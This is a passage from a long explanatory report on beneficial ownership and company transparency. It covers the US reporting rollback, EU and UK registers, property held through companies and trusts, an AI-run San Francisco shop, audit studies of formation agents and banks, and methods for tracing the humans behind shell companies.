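Opponents challenged the Act in several courts, and orders from two Texas judges halted reporting nationwide. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* reports that the duty was back in force on 18 February 2025, after the second judge suspended his own order. Less than two weeks later, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or domestic companies. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), an interim rule published on 26 March, then exempted them. About 20,000 foreign companies still had to report, less than 0.1% of the number originally covered.

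A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. Only a company formed under foreign law and registered to do business in a US state or tribal territory still has to report, and it names only its non-US owners. If all its owners are US persons, it still files a report but names no owners.

The exemption depends on where a company was formed, so a Delaware LLC does not have to report even if all its owners live abroad. This is hard to reconcile with presenting the change as relief for American small businesses.

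FinCEN will also delete information that US companies and US persons have already filed. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) says the deletion covers anyone FinCEN reasonably believes to be a US person, for example because the record is linked to a US passport. FinCEN plans a single deletion and does not expect to remove information filed after 10 February 2027. It will announce when it has finished but will not confirm individual deletions, according to Goldstein, Santangelo and colleagues, in *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*.

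The Treasury's main reason is the burden on millions of law-abiding owners, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says can be removed without compromising national security. *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* (Leddy, 2026) sets out the legal argument. The Act requires the Treasury to minimise the burden on companies, which the Treasury interprets as a requirement to balance that burden against the usefulness of the information. The Act also lets the Treasury Secretary exempt a class of companies if their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful in fighting crime.

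Critics reply that the exemption leaves little of the law in effect. Scott Greytak of Transparency International U.S., an anti-corruption group, told Leddy's publication that the exemption hinders investigations into drug cartels' finances. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns against illicit finance, warned that the United States could face criticism from FATF, which is evaluating the country. FATF accepts alternatives to a register, and the United States can point to the owners' names that banks collect. But FATF's 2023 guidance reports that countries combining several sources have been more effective than those relying on one.

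On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn both rules. Singh (2026), in *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules*, quotes their central argument that the executive "cannot repeal a law by rulemaking". The Oregon Department of Justice (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats*, adds that the rule makes it harder for state investigators to trace money.

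The states seem to have the stronger legal argument. Reporting did place a real burden on millions of companies, but FinCEN had estimated in 2022 that most would spend only about $85 on their first report. More importantly, Congress wrote domestic corporations and LLCs into the definition of a reporting company. A power to exempt a class of companies is an odd basis for exempting nearly everything the definition covers. The Treasury's best answer is that the text sets no limit on the size of a class.

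The lawsuit does not restore any reporting duty for now. The states have also asked the court to stop the deletion, which they say would break federal rules on keeping records. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether FinCEN has started the deletion. If the states win after the deletion, companies would have to file again, and it might be impossible to work out who some of the owners were in 2024.

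A separate dispute concerns whether Congress had the power to pass the Act. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Act in December 2025, and the challengers have asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. A victory for the states would have little effect if the Supreme Court later struck down the Act.

New York's LLC Transparency Act, in force since 1 January 2026, applies only to LLCs formed outside the United States and registered to do business in New York. The act borrows the federal definition of a reporting company, so its scope narrowed when the federal rule's did. The legislature passed a bill to give the act its own definition, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025.

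### Who may search the EU registers

EU companies must report their beneficial owners to a central register in their member state. The new regulation will require them to report changes within 28 days and check the information at least once a year. The dispute in Europe has been over who may see this information.

Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) states that members of the public at first had to show a "legitimate interest" to see beneficial ownership registers, until a 2018 directive opened them to everyone. In November 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that unrestricted access violated the rights to private life and data protection. The Irish Times' *ECJ ruling on company ownership branded a ‘setback’ in fight against crime* (2022) reported that Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public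 within days.

The 2022 judgment recognised that journalists and civil society groups have a legitimate interest because they help fight money laundering, as Transparency International EU pointed out at the time. A directive adopted in 2024 builds on this by presuming a legitimate interest for journalists, campaign groups and academics working on financial crime. It also covers anyone likely to do business with a company who wants to avoid a link to money laundering. Member states had until July 2026 to apply these access rules. Under them, a van dealer in Lyon could apply to see who owns a customer, but would have to give a reason.

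The Court of Justice of the European Union has since confirmed this middle position, holding on 21 May that access on proof of a legitimate interest is compatible with fundamental rights (*Anti-money laundering*, 2026, the Court's summary of the judgment). The case arose because Italian trust companies did not want to disclose their clients. The dispute had kept Italy's register from operating, according to A&O Shearman's *Operation of the register of beneficial owners*.

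In September, the Court applied similar reasoning to ordinary shareholders. Latvia had published the names, personal identification numbers and contact details of all shareholders in public limited companies, and anonymous users could download the data in bulk. Seventeen minority shareholders objected. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *EU law does not require the disclosure of information relating to all* (2026) explains that such data can reveal a person's wealth and investments, and that limiting access to people with a legitimate interest would be less intrusive.

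This concern is reasonable for someone with a few hundred shares, whose name is of little use to anyone checking the company. It is less persuasive for someone who owns 80%, decides what the company does and has limited liability.

Much depends on how officials handle requests. The Tax Justice Network argues that the legitimate-interest test had already failed before 2018, and describes how journalists and legislators investigating a former vice president for corruption had to go to court for access. Owners can also ask to be hidden if publicity would expose them to a disproportionate risk, such as kidnapping or blackmail. MLex's *Limits on access to beneficial ownership data face EU top court review* (2026) reports a pending case from Luxembourg on whether that risk must be specific to the individual. If a business needs an answer within days, asking the customer for an extract from its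 own register entry may be quicker.

### The UK's public register, and how far to trust it

Since 2016, anyone has been able to search the United Kingdom's register of people with significant control online without paying or giving a reason. An entry shows the person's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence, correspondence address and the kind of control they have. The register gives shareholdings only in bands, such as more than 25% but not more than 50%, so readers cannot use them to repeat the calculations above exactly.

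Openness makes errors easier to find but does not prevent them. Knobel's *Beneficial Ownership Verification* (2021) lists problems found in an unverified register, almost certainly the British one, since they include 500 ways of writing "British". More than 300,000 companies claimed to have no beneficial owner, and more than 400 ownership structures were circular. Some supposed owners controlled over 100 companies each, which Knobel treats as a sign of nominees, and others matched names on sanctions lists.

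These figures are stronger evidence of poor data than of crime. The 500 spellings suggest that the form had a blank box where it should have listed countries. Some of the 300,000 companies that claimed to have no owner to report were probably telling the truth, because a company with five equal owners has nobody to report, but a false claim looks the same on the register.

Companies House's identity checks should now remove many invented owners, but they cannot help when a company names no owner. UK rules also require banks to tell Companies House if what they learn about a customer's owners differs materially from the register.

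A reader can also do part of this check using public filings. UK private companies file a list of their shareholders when they are formed and report later changes in their confirmation statements. If a company reports nobody with significant control but its latest list shows one individual with 60% of the voting shares, one of the records must be wrong or out of date. If the list shows five people with 20% each, the report is plausible, but the reader would still need to know whether any of them have agreed to vote together.

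## Buying, registering and holding property

A register of beneficial owners shows which humans ultimately own or control a company, but the company itself owns its vans, buildings and stock. Only a natural or legal person can hold title, or legal ownership, because someone has to be able to sell the property, pay tax on it and answer rival claims.

The law avoids leaving property without a holder. If a UK company is dissolved while it still owns a van, the van passes to the Crown. If the caterer's will left her flat to an AI agent, the gift would fail, and the flat would go to whoever inherits the rest of her estate. American courts generally treat a deed as void if the recipient does not exist as a person, and a deed to a program should fail for the same reason.

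The holder of land must also have the right legal capacity. A child in England can own a bicycle but not the legal title to a house. If a seller transfers a house to a ten-year-old, the seller keeps the legal title and holds it in trust for the child. A company, by contrast, can own land as soon as it exists.

### Buying a kitchen in Bristol

Suppose the catering company buys a commercial kitchen in Bristol, partly with a bank loan. Both sides must sign a written contract, and the seller then transfers the kitchen by deed. But the company becomes the legal owner only when HM Land Registry, which records land ownership in England and Wales, enters the company's name in the register.

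The Land Registry leaves most identity checks to lawyers. Solicitors who handle property sales must follow the same anti-money-laundering regulations as banks, so the company's solicitor must identify its beneficial owners and whoever gives instructions on its behalf. The application to the Land Registry names the lawyer acting for each side, and a party without one generally has to supply evidence of identity. The bank makes its own checks and may ask a director for a personal guarantee.

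| The company's role | Humans identified | Where to find their names |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Whoever signs the contract | The parties' copies |
| Solicitor's client | Beneficial owners and whoever gives instructions | The solicitor's confidential file |
| Borrower | Beneficial owners and whoever signs the mortgage | The bank's file and the mortgage deed |
| Registered owner | None | The land register gives only the company's name and number |

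Anyone can buy a copy of the register entry for a few pounds. A reader also has to search Companies House to get from the company's name to the caterer. The Land Registry also sells copies of the mortgage deed, which shows who signed for the company.

Checks on the seller matter just as much. In *Dreamvar v Mishcon de Reya* (2018), a company had paid £1.1 million for a London house to an impostor posing as its owner, and never got the title. The Court of Appeal held both sides' solicitors liable for the loss, which gives lawyers a strong reason to check that sellers are who they claim to be.

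### Property held by trustees and foundations

A trust separates legal ownership of property from the right to benefit from it. If the caterer transfers the kitchen to her sister to hold for the caterer's children, the sister becomes the trustee and legal owner. She can lease or sell the kitchen, but she must use the rent and the proceeds for the children, who can sue her if she keeps the money.

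An English trust is not a legal person, so its trustees sign its contracts and are personally liable on them, though they can usually recover the cost from the trust's property. A trustee can be a company. The land register names the trustees but not the beneficiaries. It often contains a restriction that stops a sole owner from selling alone. This restriction is a sign of a trust, but it also applies to many ordinary couples who own a home in shares.

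English courts have required most trusts to have human beneficiaries since *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), because otherwise nobody could ask a court to enforce them. Charitable trusts are the main exception, and the Attorney General can enforce those. The courts have also tolerated a few trusts for animals. In *Re Dean* (1889), the court upheld a man's gift of £750 a year for the upkeep of his horses and hounds, although the animals could not sue if the trustees neglected them.

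Some places allow trusts for a purpose. Jersey and the Cayman Islands require such a trust to have an enforcer, who can hold the trustees to that purpose. The US Uniform Trust Code, which most states have enacted, allows non-charitable purpose trusts for up to 21 years and lets a court appoint someone to enforce them. A trust to keep a particular AI model running would probably be of this kind. The model would own nothing, and the trustees would own the money and pay for the computers.

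A foundation is a legal person that owns its own assets and has no shareholders. For example, the Dutch foundation Stichting INGKA Foundation owns the largest operator of IKEA stores. Nobody owns the foundation, but a board must run it. Jersey requires a foundation to have a council with at least one regulated member, and a guardian who supervises the council. Since such a structure has no owner, it is more useful to ask who sits on the council or acts as trustee and, if that is a company, who runs it.

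### The UK register of foreign owners

Until March 2022, a foreign company could own British land without disclosing on a public register who owned or controlled it. Parliament created the Register of Overseas Entities that month, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It applies to foreign companies and other legal persons that own freehold land or leases of more than seven years. About 32,000 were expected to register.

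Before a foreign company can become the registered owner of land, it must give Companies House the names of its beneficial owners, and a UK-regulated agent, such as a solicitor, must verify the information. The company receives an identification number and must update its entry every year. If it fails to register or update, the Land Registry will normally refuse to register a buyer, a long lease or a mortgage.

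If a Guernsey company owned the Bristol kitchen, the caterer's solicitor would therefore need to confirm that its entry was current before paying. Otherwise the catering company could pay for the kitchen and be unable to register its title. Blocking registration works better than a fine because the buyer's lawyer has a strong reason to enforce the rule.

The duty is limited by the same ownership threshold that applies to UK companies, and in England and Wales it does not cover land that a foreign company bought before 1999. Trusts have caused the largest gap. If a trust owns the Guernsey company, the public entry may show only a professional trustee. Companies House also collects details of the people who set up the trust and those who benefit from it, but at first it shared these only with public authorities.

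In *Catch me if you can* (2023), Arun Advani, Andy Summers and colleagues studied the register and found that information about beneficial owners was missing or closed to the public for about 109,000 (71%) of 152,000 properties held through overseas companies. Most of these gaps came from the design of the law, and far fewer from owners breaking it.

That figure overstates the present gap, because people have been able to apply to Companies House for trust information since 31 August 2025. But applicants have to know what to ask for, and some requests need a specific reason, such as an investigation into money laundering. When a public entry names only a trust company, a buyer or lender can ask the seller for the trust details.

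### The suspended US rule on unfinanced home sales

American counties keep most land records, and a deed to an LLC names the LLC but not its owners. A bank that lends to the LLC has to identify those owners, but an LLC that buys without a loan may face no such check. FinCEN (2024) issued a nationwide rule requiring professionals involved in sales without a loan to report the individuals behind the buyer.

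That rule is not in force as of December 2026. A federal court in Texas vacated it on 19 March, less than three weeks after reporting began. According to FinCEN's *Residential Real Estate Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), nobody has to file reports or is liable for not filing them while the court's order stands.

The rule covers a transfer if four conditions are met:

1. The property is a home for one to four families, or land on which the buyer intends to build one.
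2. The buyer has no mortgage on it from a lender with anti-money-laundering duties.
3. The buyer is a company, another entity or a trust.
4. No exception applies, such as those for inheritance and divorce.

The reporting requirement has no minimum price and covers gifts. The report names the buyer's beneficial owners and the individuals who sign for the buyer, and is stored in a database closed to the public. However, the professional who files it may rely on a written certification from the buyer's side unless there is reason to doubt the certification, and doesn't have to keep a copy of anyone's identity document. This is a weaker check than a bank makes when it opens an account.

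FinCEN expects every company to have at least one human with substantial control, and so at least one beneficial owner to report, but it accepts that some trusts have no beneficial owner to report. An example might be a trust that has several beneficiaries, whose only trustee is a bank, and whose creator cannot take the property back. The bank is exempt, and nobody else has enough power over the property to count as a beneficial owner.

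The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas gave its reasons in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). The Bank Secrecy Act lets FinCEN demand reports of "any suspicious transaction", and FinCEN argued that unfinanced transfers to companies and trusts were suspicious as a class. Since 2016 it had issued temporary orders requiring title insurers to report such purchases above a set price in selected cities. About 42% of the transfers reported between 2017 and early 2024 involved a party that was also the subject of a suspicious activity report.

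The judge answered that FinCEN had chosen those places and prices for monitoring, and that banks may report too much out of caution. The figure therefore could not show that all of the 800,000 to 850,000 transfers covered each year were suspicious. FinCEN also relied on its power to make businesses maintain "procedures", but the judge held that this did not authorise the reports either.

The criticism of the 42% figure is sound. The title company that brought the case argued, less convincingly, that these buyers almost always pay from an account at a bank with its own anti-money-laundering programme. The bank knows its own customer, but that customer may not be the company that ends up owning the house.

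Two other district courts reached different conclusions, in cases Mondaq identifies as *Fidelity* in Florida and *Corley* in Texas. The government appealed the order on 11 May, according to Adams and Reese's *Notice of Appeal Filed Following Vacatur of FinCEN Residential Real Estate Transfers* (2026). The appeal was still pending in late August, when Advalis, a compliance firm, told the court that the burden seemed far lower than the government had projected (MLex, *Compliance firm files amicus brief in US appeal of real estate rule*, 2026). FinCEN had estimated a first-year cost of $428 million to $690 million.

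Fidelity, a title insurance group, has appealed separately to the Eleventh Circuit, and the American Land Title Association (2026) filed a brief supporting it. The two appeals courts could disagree, which would make a Supreme Court case more likely.

Even if the government wins, nobody will have to report sales that took place while the order was in force. Someone investigating a house that an LLC bought outright this summer therefore can't rely on a report. The county's copy of the deed may not identify a human behind the LLC at first, since usually only the seller signs it. When the LLC sells the house, a human will have to sign for it before a notary, and that name will go on record.

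### Inventions made by a machine

Land and goods normally have an owner who can pass title to the next one, but a new invention has no previous owner, so the law must decide who first holds the right to it. The UK Supreme Court considered this question in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023). Stephen Thaler, an American technologist, had applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor.

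Under the Patents Act 1977, the right to a patent belongs first to the inventor, or to someone who can trace a right from the inventor. The court held unanimously that an inventor must be a natural person. DABUS was not a person of any kind, so it could not be an inventor and had no right it could pass to Thaler.

Thaler also argued that he owned the inventions because he owned the machine, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The court refused to extend that rule from physical things to inventions. It did not decide whether an invention that a machine makes alone should be patentable. It indicated that Thaler might have had a better case if he had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a tool.

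If the catering company's AI agent came up with a new oven, the company would therefore need a human who had contributed enough to count as the inventor, and a contract or employment rule that transferred the human's right to the company. The company needs neither when the agent orders an oven from a shop, because the shop already owns the oven and sells it directly to the company, so the agent never has to own it.

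### Who owns the shop that Luna runs

The AI startup Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent named Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). On its website, the shop calls itself the city's "first AI-owned boutique" and Luna its "Owner".

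Andon Labs remained the legal tenant of the shop it handed to the AI agent Luna. Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease before handing over the space. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* says the owners gave the agent $100,000 and the lease, but legally they gave it a budget and the use of the shop.

Fortune (2026) reports that the staff are also formally employees of Andon Labs. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

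There is less public evidence about the permits. A California shop needs a seller's permit from the state tax department, and San Francisco requires businesses to register with the city. Luna cannot hold either, because the applicant must be a natural or legal person. The holder is probably Andon Labs or a company it set up for the shop. Anyone can check the city's public business register, which lists the owner's name beside the trade name.

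The stock most likely belongs to the same company, since Luna buys it with the company's money. The supplier's invoices would confirm this, except for any goods on consignment, which the supplier owns until a customer buys them.

By September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described the shop in its headline as "losing money fast". Luna, the AI that runs the shop, has no money of its own. If the shop closes before the lease ends, the landlord can claim unpaid rent from Andon Labs, and from its founders only if they guaranteed the lease.

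## Finding the human behind a shell company

Andon Labs signed the lease for Luna's shop in its own name, so the landlord knows whom to bill. A shell company has no significant business or staff of its own, and its creditors may have only its name, registration number and postal address. Most shell companies are lawful, and a business group might use one to hold shares or own a building. Shell companies become a problem when nobody can connect them to a human.

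FATF and Egmont Group's *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) analyses 106 cases in which someone hid who owned a company or its assets. The Egmont Group is a network of the national offices that receive banks' reports of suspicious activity. In most of the cases, the owner exercised control through other companies or helpers but also kept some direct control. An investigator should therefore look for a point where the owner deals with the company personally, such as a bank login, a signature or a household bill that the company paid.

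### Where the link breaks and what trace remains

Shell companies can be owned through a chain, in which a company in one country belongs to a company in another, which may belong to a third. Each registry records at most the next link, and police generally cannot demand documents abroad without local help. *The Puppet Masters*, a World Bank study of large-scale corruption (van der Does de Willebois, Halter and colleagues, 2011), warns that owners may deliberately scatter the documents across countries.

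The best source in each country is usually the file kept by the firm that formed or administers the company there. One investigator told the study that a registry could supply only a name, while the firm could add telephone numbers, family details and real estate. The other important file is the bank's, because banks see the payments. A law firm may claim that its file is privileged, but some countries deny the privilege to lawyers who were only handling a transaction.

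A nominee is a real person who appears on a company's records in place of its actual owner. Some nominees are professionals who serve many companies. Others, often called straw men, are the owner's relatives or associates. FATF and Egmont Group found nominees, particularly straw men, in a large majority of their cases. Most countries allow nominees, and an identity check alone will not expose one, because the nominee's passport is genuine.

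A professional nominee usually has a written agreement with whoever gives the instructions, and someone pays the nominee's fee. The nominee or their firm should hold records of the agreement and the payments. A straw man may have no such agreement, so an investigator has to ask whether the person fits the role. A student who appears as the owner of a £5 million building should be able to explain where the money came from. The bank's records of who operates the account may be better evidence of who controls the company than the list of shareholders.

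A shelf company is one that a formation agent registers and leaves dormant until a customer buys it. Its incorporation date is accurate but can make a new business look old. Van der Does de Willebois and colleagues report prices of up to $35,000 for a company more than ten years old. The agent's records of the sale and payment should identify the buyer, if the agent kept them. They quote a US Justice Department official who warned in 2009 that investigations often end at an agent who sold the company long ago and kept no record of the buyer.

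Raúl Salinas, the brother of a former Mexican president, moved about $100 million out of Mexico between 1992 and 1994 with Citibank's help. The bank set up a company called Trocca to hold his assets. Three Panamanian shelf companies, all formed in 1979, served as its directors, and a Cayman Islands shelf company was a main shareholder. No document named Salinas as the owner of the accounts, but the bankers who arranged the structure knew he was their client. The case is better evidence of concealment than of crime, because Mexican courts later cleared him of illicit enrichment.

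Before two companies can own each other, like John's companies A and B in Knobel's example, somebody has to hold the first shares. Old shareholder lists at the registry, or transfer forms kept by the company or its agent, should name that person. In the UK, a company generally cannot hold shares in its own parent, and a transfer of such shares to it is void, so John would still own A if A and B were UK companies.

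Formation agents who do not check their customers' identity keep the fewest records of who is behind a company. For *The Puppet Masters*, researchers formed an English company through an agent that asked for no proof of identity. The agent issued bearer share warrants, which belong to whoever holds them, and then removed its own name from the list of shareholders without adding another. The UK abolished bearer shares in 2015. Even in such a case, the bank or card company that processed the payment to the agent should know who paid.

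### An experiment with 3,773 formation agents

To find out how common such agents are, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries (*Global Shell Games*). They sent the emails between March 2011 and July 2012 (*Appendices* to their 2014 book). They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company to reduce tax, limit liability and keep their affairs confidential. The emails asked what the company would cost and usually which identity documents the agent needed.

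The researchers varied the customer at random. The low-risk customer came from a country such as Denmark or New Zealand. Another came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. A third was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the international rules, threatened penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

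An agent complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. Of the agents' replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including the 22% that asked for none. Many of the other 52% were refusals rather than requests for proper identification. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) counts 7,146 emails instead of 7,466, and its breakdown implies that only about 25% of replies asked for certified identification. Another 26% accepted something weaker and 27% refused the business.

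Anonymous companies were easiest to obtain in rich countries and hardest in tax havens, the opposite of what most people expected. The researchers calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 8 agents in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens before one offered a company without requiring identification. The 2022 paper puts the figure for rich countries at around 10, which does not change the order. In Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas, no agent made such an offer. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, reports the same pattern, but it comes from the same research programme, so it is not independent confirmation.

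FATF and its richer members had pressed tax havens to regulate the agents who form companies, but the United States did not regulate its own. American agents rarely replied, but 41.5% of those that did asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the mainly foreign sample. Only 10 of the 1,722 agents in the American sample asked for a certified document.

Obvious warning signs made little difference. In the international sample, 8.7% of emails from low-risk customers led to an offer of a company without identification, as did 8.9% of those suggesting corruption. The rate was lower, at 5.4%, for emails from an apparent terrorist financier. Telling agents about the rules had no clear effect, though mentioning the US tax authority made American agents more careful. Offering extra money reduced requests for certified documents from 18.9% of emails to 14.2%.

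About half the emails in the international sample and 77% in the American one got no answer. The results would be less worrying if the agents who didn't reply had stayed silent out of caution. To check, the researchers sent them a harmless question about whether they were still in business, and more than 90% ignored that too.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails.

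| Result of the email | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Offer with no identification | 8.7% | 10% |
| Some identification, but not certified | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |

Findley and colleagues are cautious about the apparent decline because the two rounds used different lists of agents. The second column also adds up to slightly more than 100%. The safer conclusion is that a decade of new rules had brought no visible improvement.

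Both rounds predate compulsory identity checks in the UK and the current generation of AI forgeries, so they cannot show how easy it is to get an anonymous company today. The researchers found the agents through web searches, so the lists were not random samples. They asked only what an agent would require and did not buy a company, so the results do not show how well agents examined the documents they received.

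### The same test on banks

An anonymous company is much less useful without a bank account. For their next experiment, described in the 2021 draft *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up a dozen real entities, nearly all of them companies. Some were in low-risk Australia and New Zealand, and others were in places that banks should associate with tax evasion, corruption or terrorism. They then sent 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks, requesting an account and asking what documents the bank would need. This time they used their real names and gave true information, but did not mention the study.

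Banks answered 22.7% of the emails. They treated risky customers only slightly differently from safe ones, although the 116 scholars whom the researchers had asked to predict the results expected large differences. A demand for secrecy or a connection with Pakistan led to more refusals, but the banks did not ask the remaining risky customers for identification more often. The stated size of the business, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, made no significant difference.

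The draft calls banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". Findley, Nielson and Sharman are more cautious in a summary of the published article, *Banking bad?* (2024), where they conclude that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk customers. They suggest that banks follow routines instead of judging each customer.

The most useful result for someone reviewing a bank's files is that about a third of the banks' replies that asked for identity documents did not say the documents had to be the owner's. An employee or nominee could therefore have supplied their own.

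The experiment is good evidence of how banks handled first contact. It is weaker evidence of how many anonymous accounts they opened, because the banks were only answering enquiries and some might have asked for the owner's passport later. The emails are also more than five years old.

### Evidence from real cases

In the blog post *Global Shell Games*, Sharman reports that 150 of the 213 corruption cases reviewed for *The Puppet Masters* involved shell companies or, less often, trusts. The laundered money totaled $56.4 billion. In most of the 150 cases, the money was in a bank account. Where ownership information was available, a professional had usually set up or managed the company.

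In 2002, Kenya invited bids for a new passport printing system. A French firm bid €6 million, but the government signed a contract for €31.89 million with Anglo-Leasing and Finance, an unknown UK company with a post office box in Liverpool. Anglo-Leasing planned to hire the French firm to do the work. Leaked documents suggested that senior politicians meant to keep the difference, but investigators could not find out who controlled the company. Nobody had been convicted of corruption by 2011, when the World Bank's study appeared.

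Investigators learned much more from bank records in the case of Anthony Seminerio, a New York State Assembly member who took corrupt payments through a supposed consulting firm. The firm's account was registered at his home address, only he and his wife could sign for it, and it paid no employees. A court sentenced him to six years in prison in 2010.

FATF and Egmont Group also found professionals involved in most of their cases. Investigators judged about half of these professionals to be complicit, while others were careless or deceived. Only four had reported a suspicion to the authorities. Accountants appeared least often but were more likely to be complicit than lawyers or company service firms. Because the firm holding the file may or may not be complicit, an investigator should consider securing the records before asking questions.

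Both collections contain only schemes that came to light, so they are a better guide to methods than to how common concealment is. The Tax Justice Network's Financial Secrecy Index ranks countries by combining the secrecy of their laws with the amount of financial business they do for foreigners. A small country can therefore rank below the United States, which came first in 2025, even if its laws are more secretive.

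The UK register used to accept obviously false names. Findley and colleagues mention an owner called Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Since March 2024, Companies House has been able to question and reject suspicious filings and strike off companies registered on a false basis. But when it began checking identities, it said that checks on the officers of companies recorded as controlling other companies would come later, so those officers may still be unverified.

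### Tracing a deposit through three companies

Suppose the caterer pays a £20,000 deposit to a dealer called Quayside Vans Ltd and no van arrives. Companies House shows one director, who turns out to be a professional nominee, and one shareholder, a Delaware LLC. The caterer's solicitor could make these requests:

| Company | Request | Answer in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Quayside Vans Ltd, UK | Ask the High Court to order Quayside's bank to disclose its account-opening file and payments | The nominee opened the account and sent the deposit to the LLC |
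| The LLC, Delaware | Ask a US federal court to order the LLC's registered agent and bank to produce their records for the English case | The bank's form names the nominee again, but the LLC's operating agreement names a Jersey company as its only member |
| The Jersey company | Ask Jersey's Royal Court to order the firm that administers the company to disclose its owner and instructions | The file has a certified passport copy for Helen Marsh and her emails about the deposit |

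The English order is called a Norwich Pharmacal order, after a 1973 case. It requires someone who became mixed up in wrongdoing, even innocently, to disclose information that the victim needs. The solicitor can also ask the court to forbid the bank from warning its customer and to freeze any remaining money.

Marsh could be another nominee, so the passport copy isn't enough. Her emails are better evidence because they show her giving instructions. If the payments also show that the deposit went towards her rent, both the file and the payments point to her as the human behind the company.

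Court orders in three countries would probably cost more than £20,000, so most victims of a fraud this size would have to rely on the police. Police can make similar requests through formal legal assistance between governments, which is often slow. Egmont Group members can exchange information faster, but investigators usually have to make a formal request before they can use it in court.

A compliance officer who sees the same structure before any money moves has an easier job, because they can ask the customer for the LLC's operating agreement, the Jersey company's list of shareholders and the owner's certified passport. They can also ask why a van dealer needs a company in Jersey. If the customer will not answer, the officer can turn the customer away.

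### Holding the human responsible

Finding Marsh does not make her liable for Quayside's debts. But if she had Quayside take the deposit knowing that no van existed, the caterer can sue her for her own deceit. The House of Lords confirmed in *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* (2002) that a director who commits fraud cannot escape liability by saying that he acted for the company.

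If Marsh did nothing wrong herself, the caterer could ask a court to disregard the company's separate personality, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. In a 1974 case quoted by van der Does de Willebois and colleagues, the English judge Lord Denning called a financier's companies his "puppets" and was willing to pierce the veil. English courts are now much more reluctant. Under the leading judgment in *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), a court can do so only if someone deliberately uses a company they control to evade an existing legal obligation. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), for example, a man who had agreed to sell his house transferred it to his own company to avoid completing the sale. The court ordered both him and the company to complete the sale.

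A court can identify the person behind a company without piercing the corporate veil. In *Prest*, a wife sought properties owned by her husband's companies in their divorce. The Supreme Court refused to disregard the companies but found that they held seven properties on trust for him, so he had to give those properties up. An investigator should therefore find out who paid for an asset as well as who owns the company that holds it.

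American courts apply state law and are generally more willing to pierce the veil. They commonly ask whether the owner treated the company as separate, for instance by keeping its money apart from their own, and whether respecting the separation would allow fraud or injustice. Keeping little money in the company may count against the owner but is often not enough. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian. A business that gives each AI agent its own LLC, as Crawford recommends, could rely on the same reasoning.

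Disqualification protects future creditors. An English court can ban an unfit director from running companies for 2 to 15 years, and the ban can cover someone who directed the company from behind the scenes. Breaking the ban is a crime and makes the person liable for debts the company incurs while they are involved. FATF and Egmont Group warn that nominees can help people get around such bans. English law partly addresses this by making a manager who knowingly follows a banned person's instructions liable too. The United States has no general equivalent for private companies, although courts can bar people from running public ones.

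In the UK, knowingly giving Companies House false information is punishable by up to two years in prison, and Companies House can impose penalties of up to £10,000 without going to court. Enforcement began badly, because the first person convicted of falsifying the register, in 2018, was Kevin Brewer, a businessman who had registered companies in politicians' names to show how easy it was and had told the politicians about it.

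These offences are easiest to prove against whoever is named on the record, who may not be the person in control. In December 2009, authorities in Bangkok found North Korean weapons on a plane leased by a New Zealand shell company. A court convicted the company's director, but only of giving false addresses. *Compliance, experiments, transnational relations*, the opening chapter of the book on the experiments, discusses the firm that set up the company.

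## Whether a company can lawfully be left with no human in it

Each shell company in these cases had a human behind it, even when investigators never learned who it was. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that an American LLC could lawfully have no human in it and act on a program's output instead. The difficult part is having nobody in charge. A foundation also has no owner, but it needs a board. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined another ownerless entity, a corporation that bought back all its own shares.

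### Bayern's four premises

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, introduced the argument, and Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, defended it. It has four premises:

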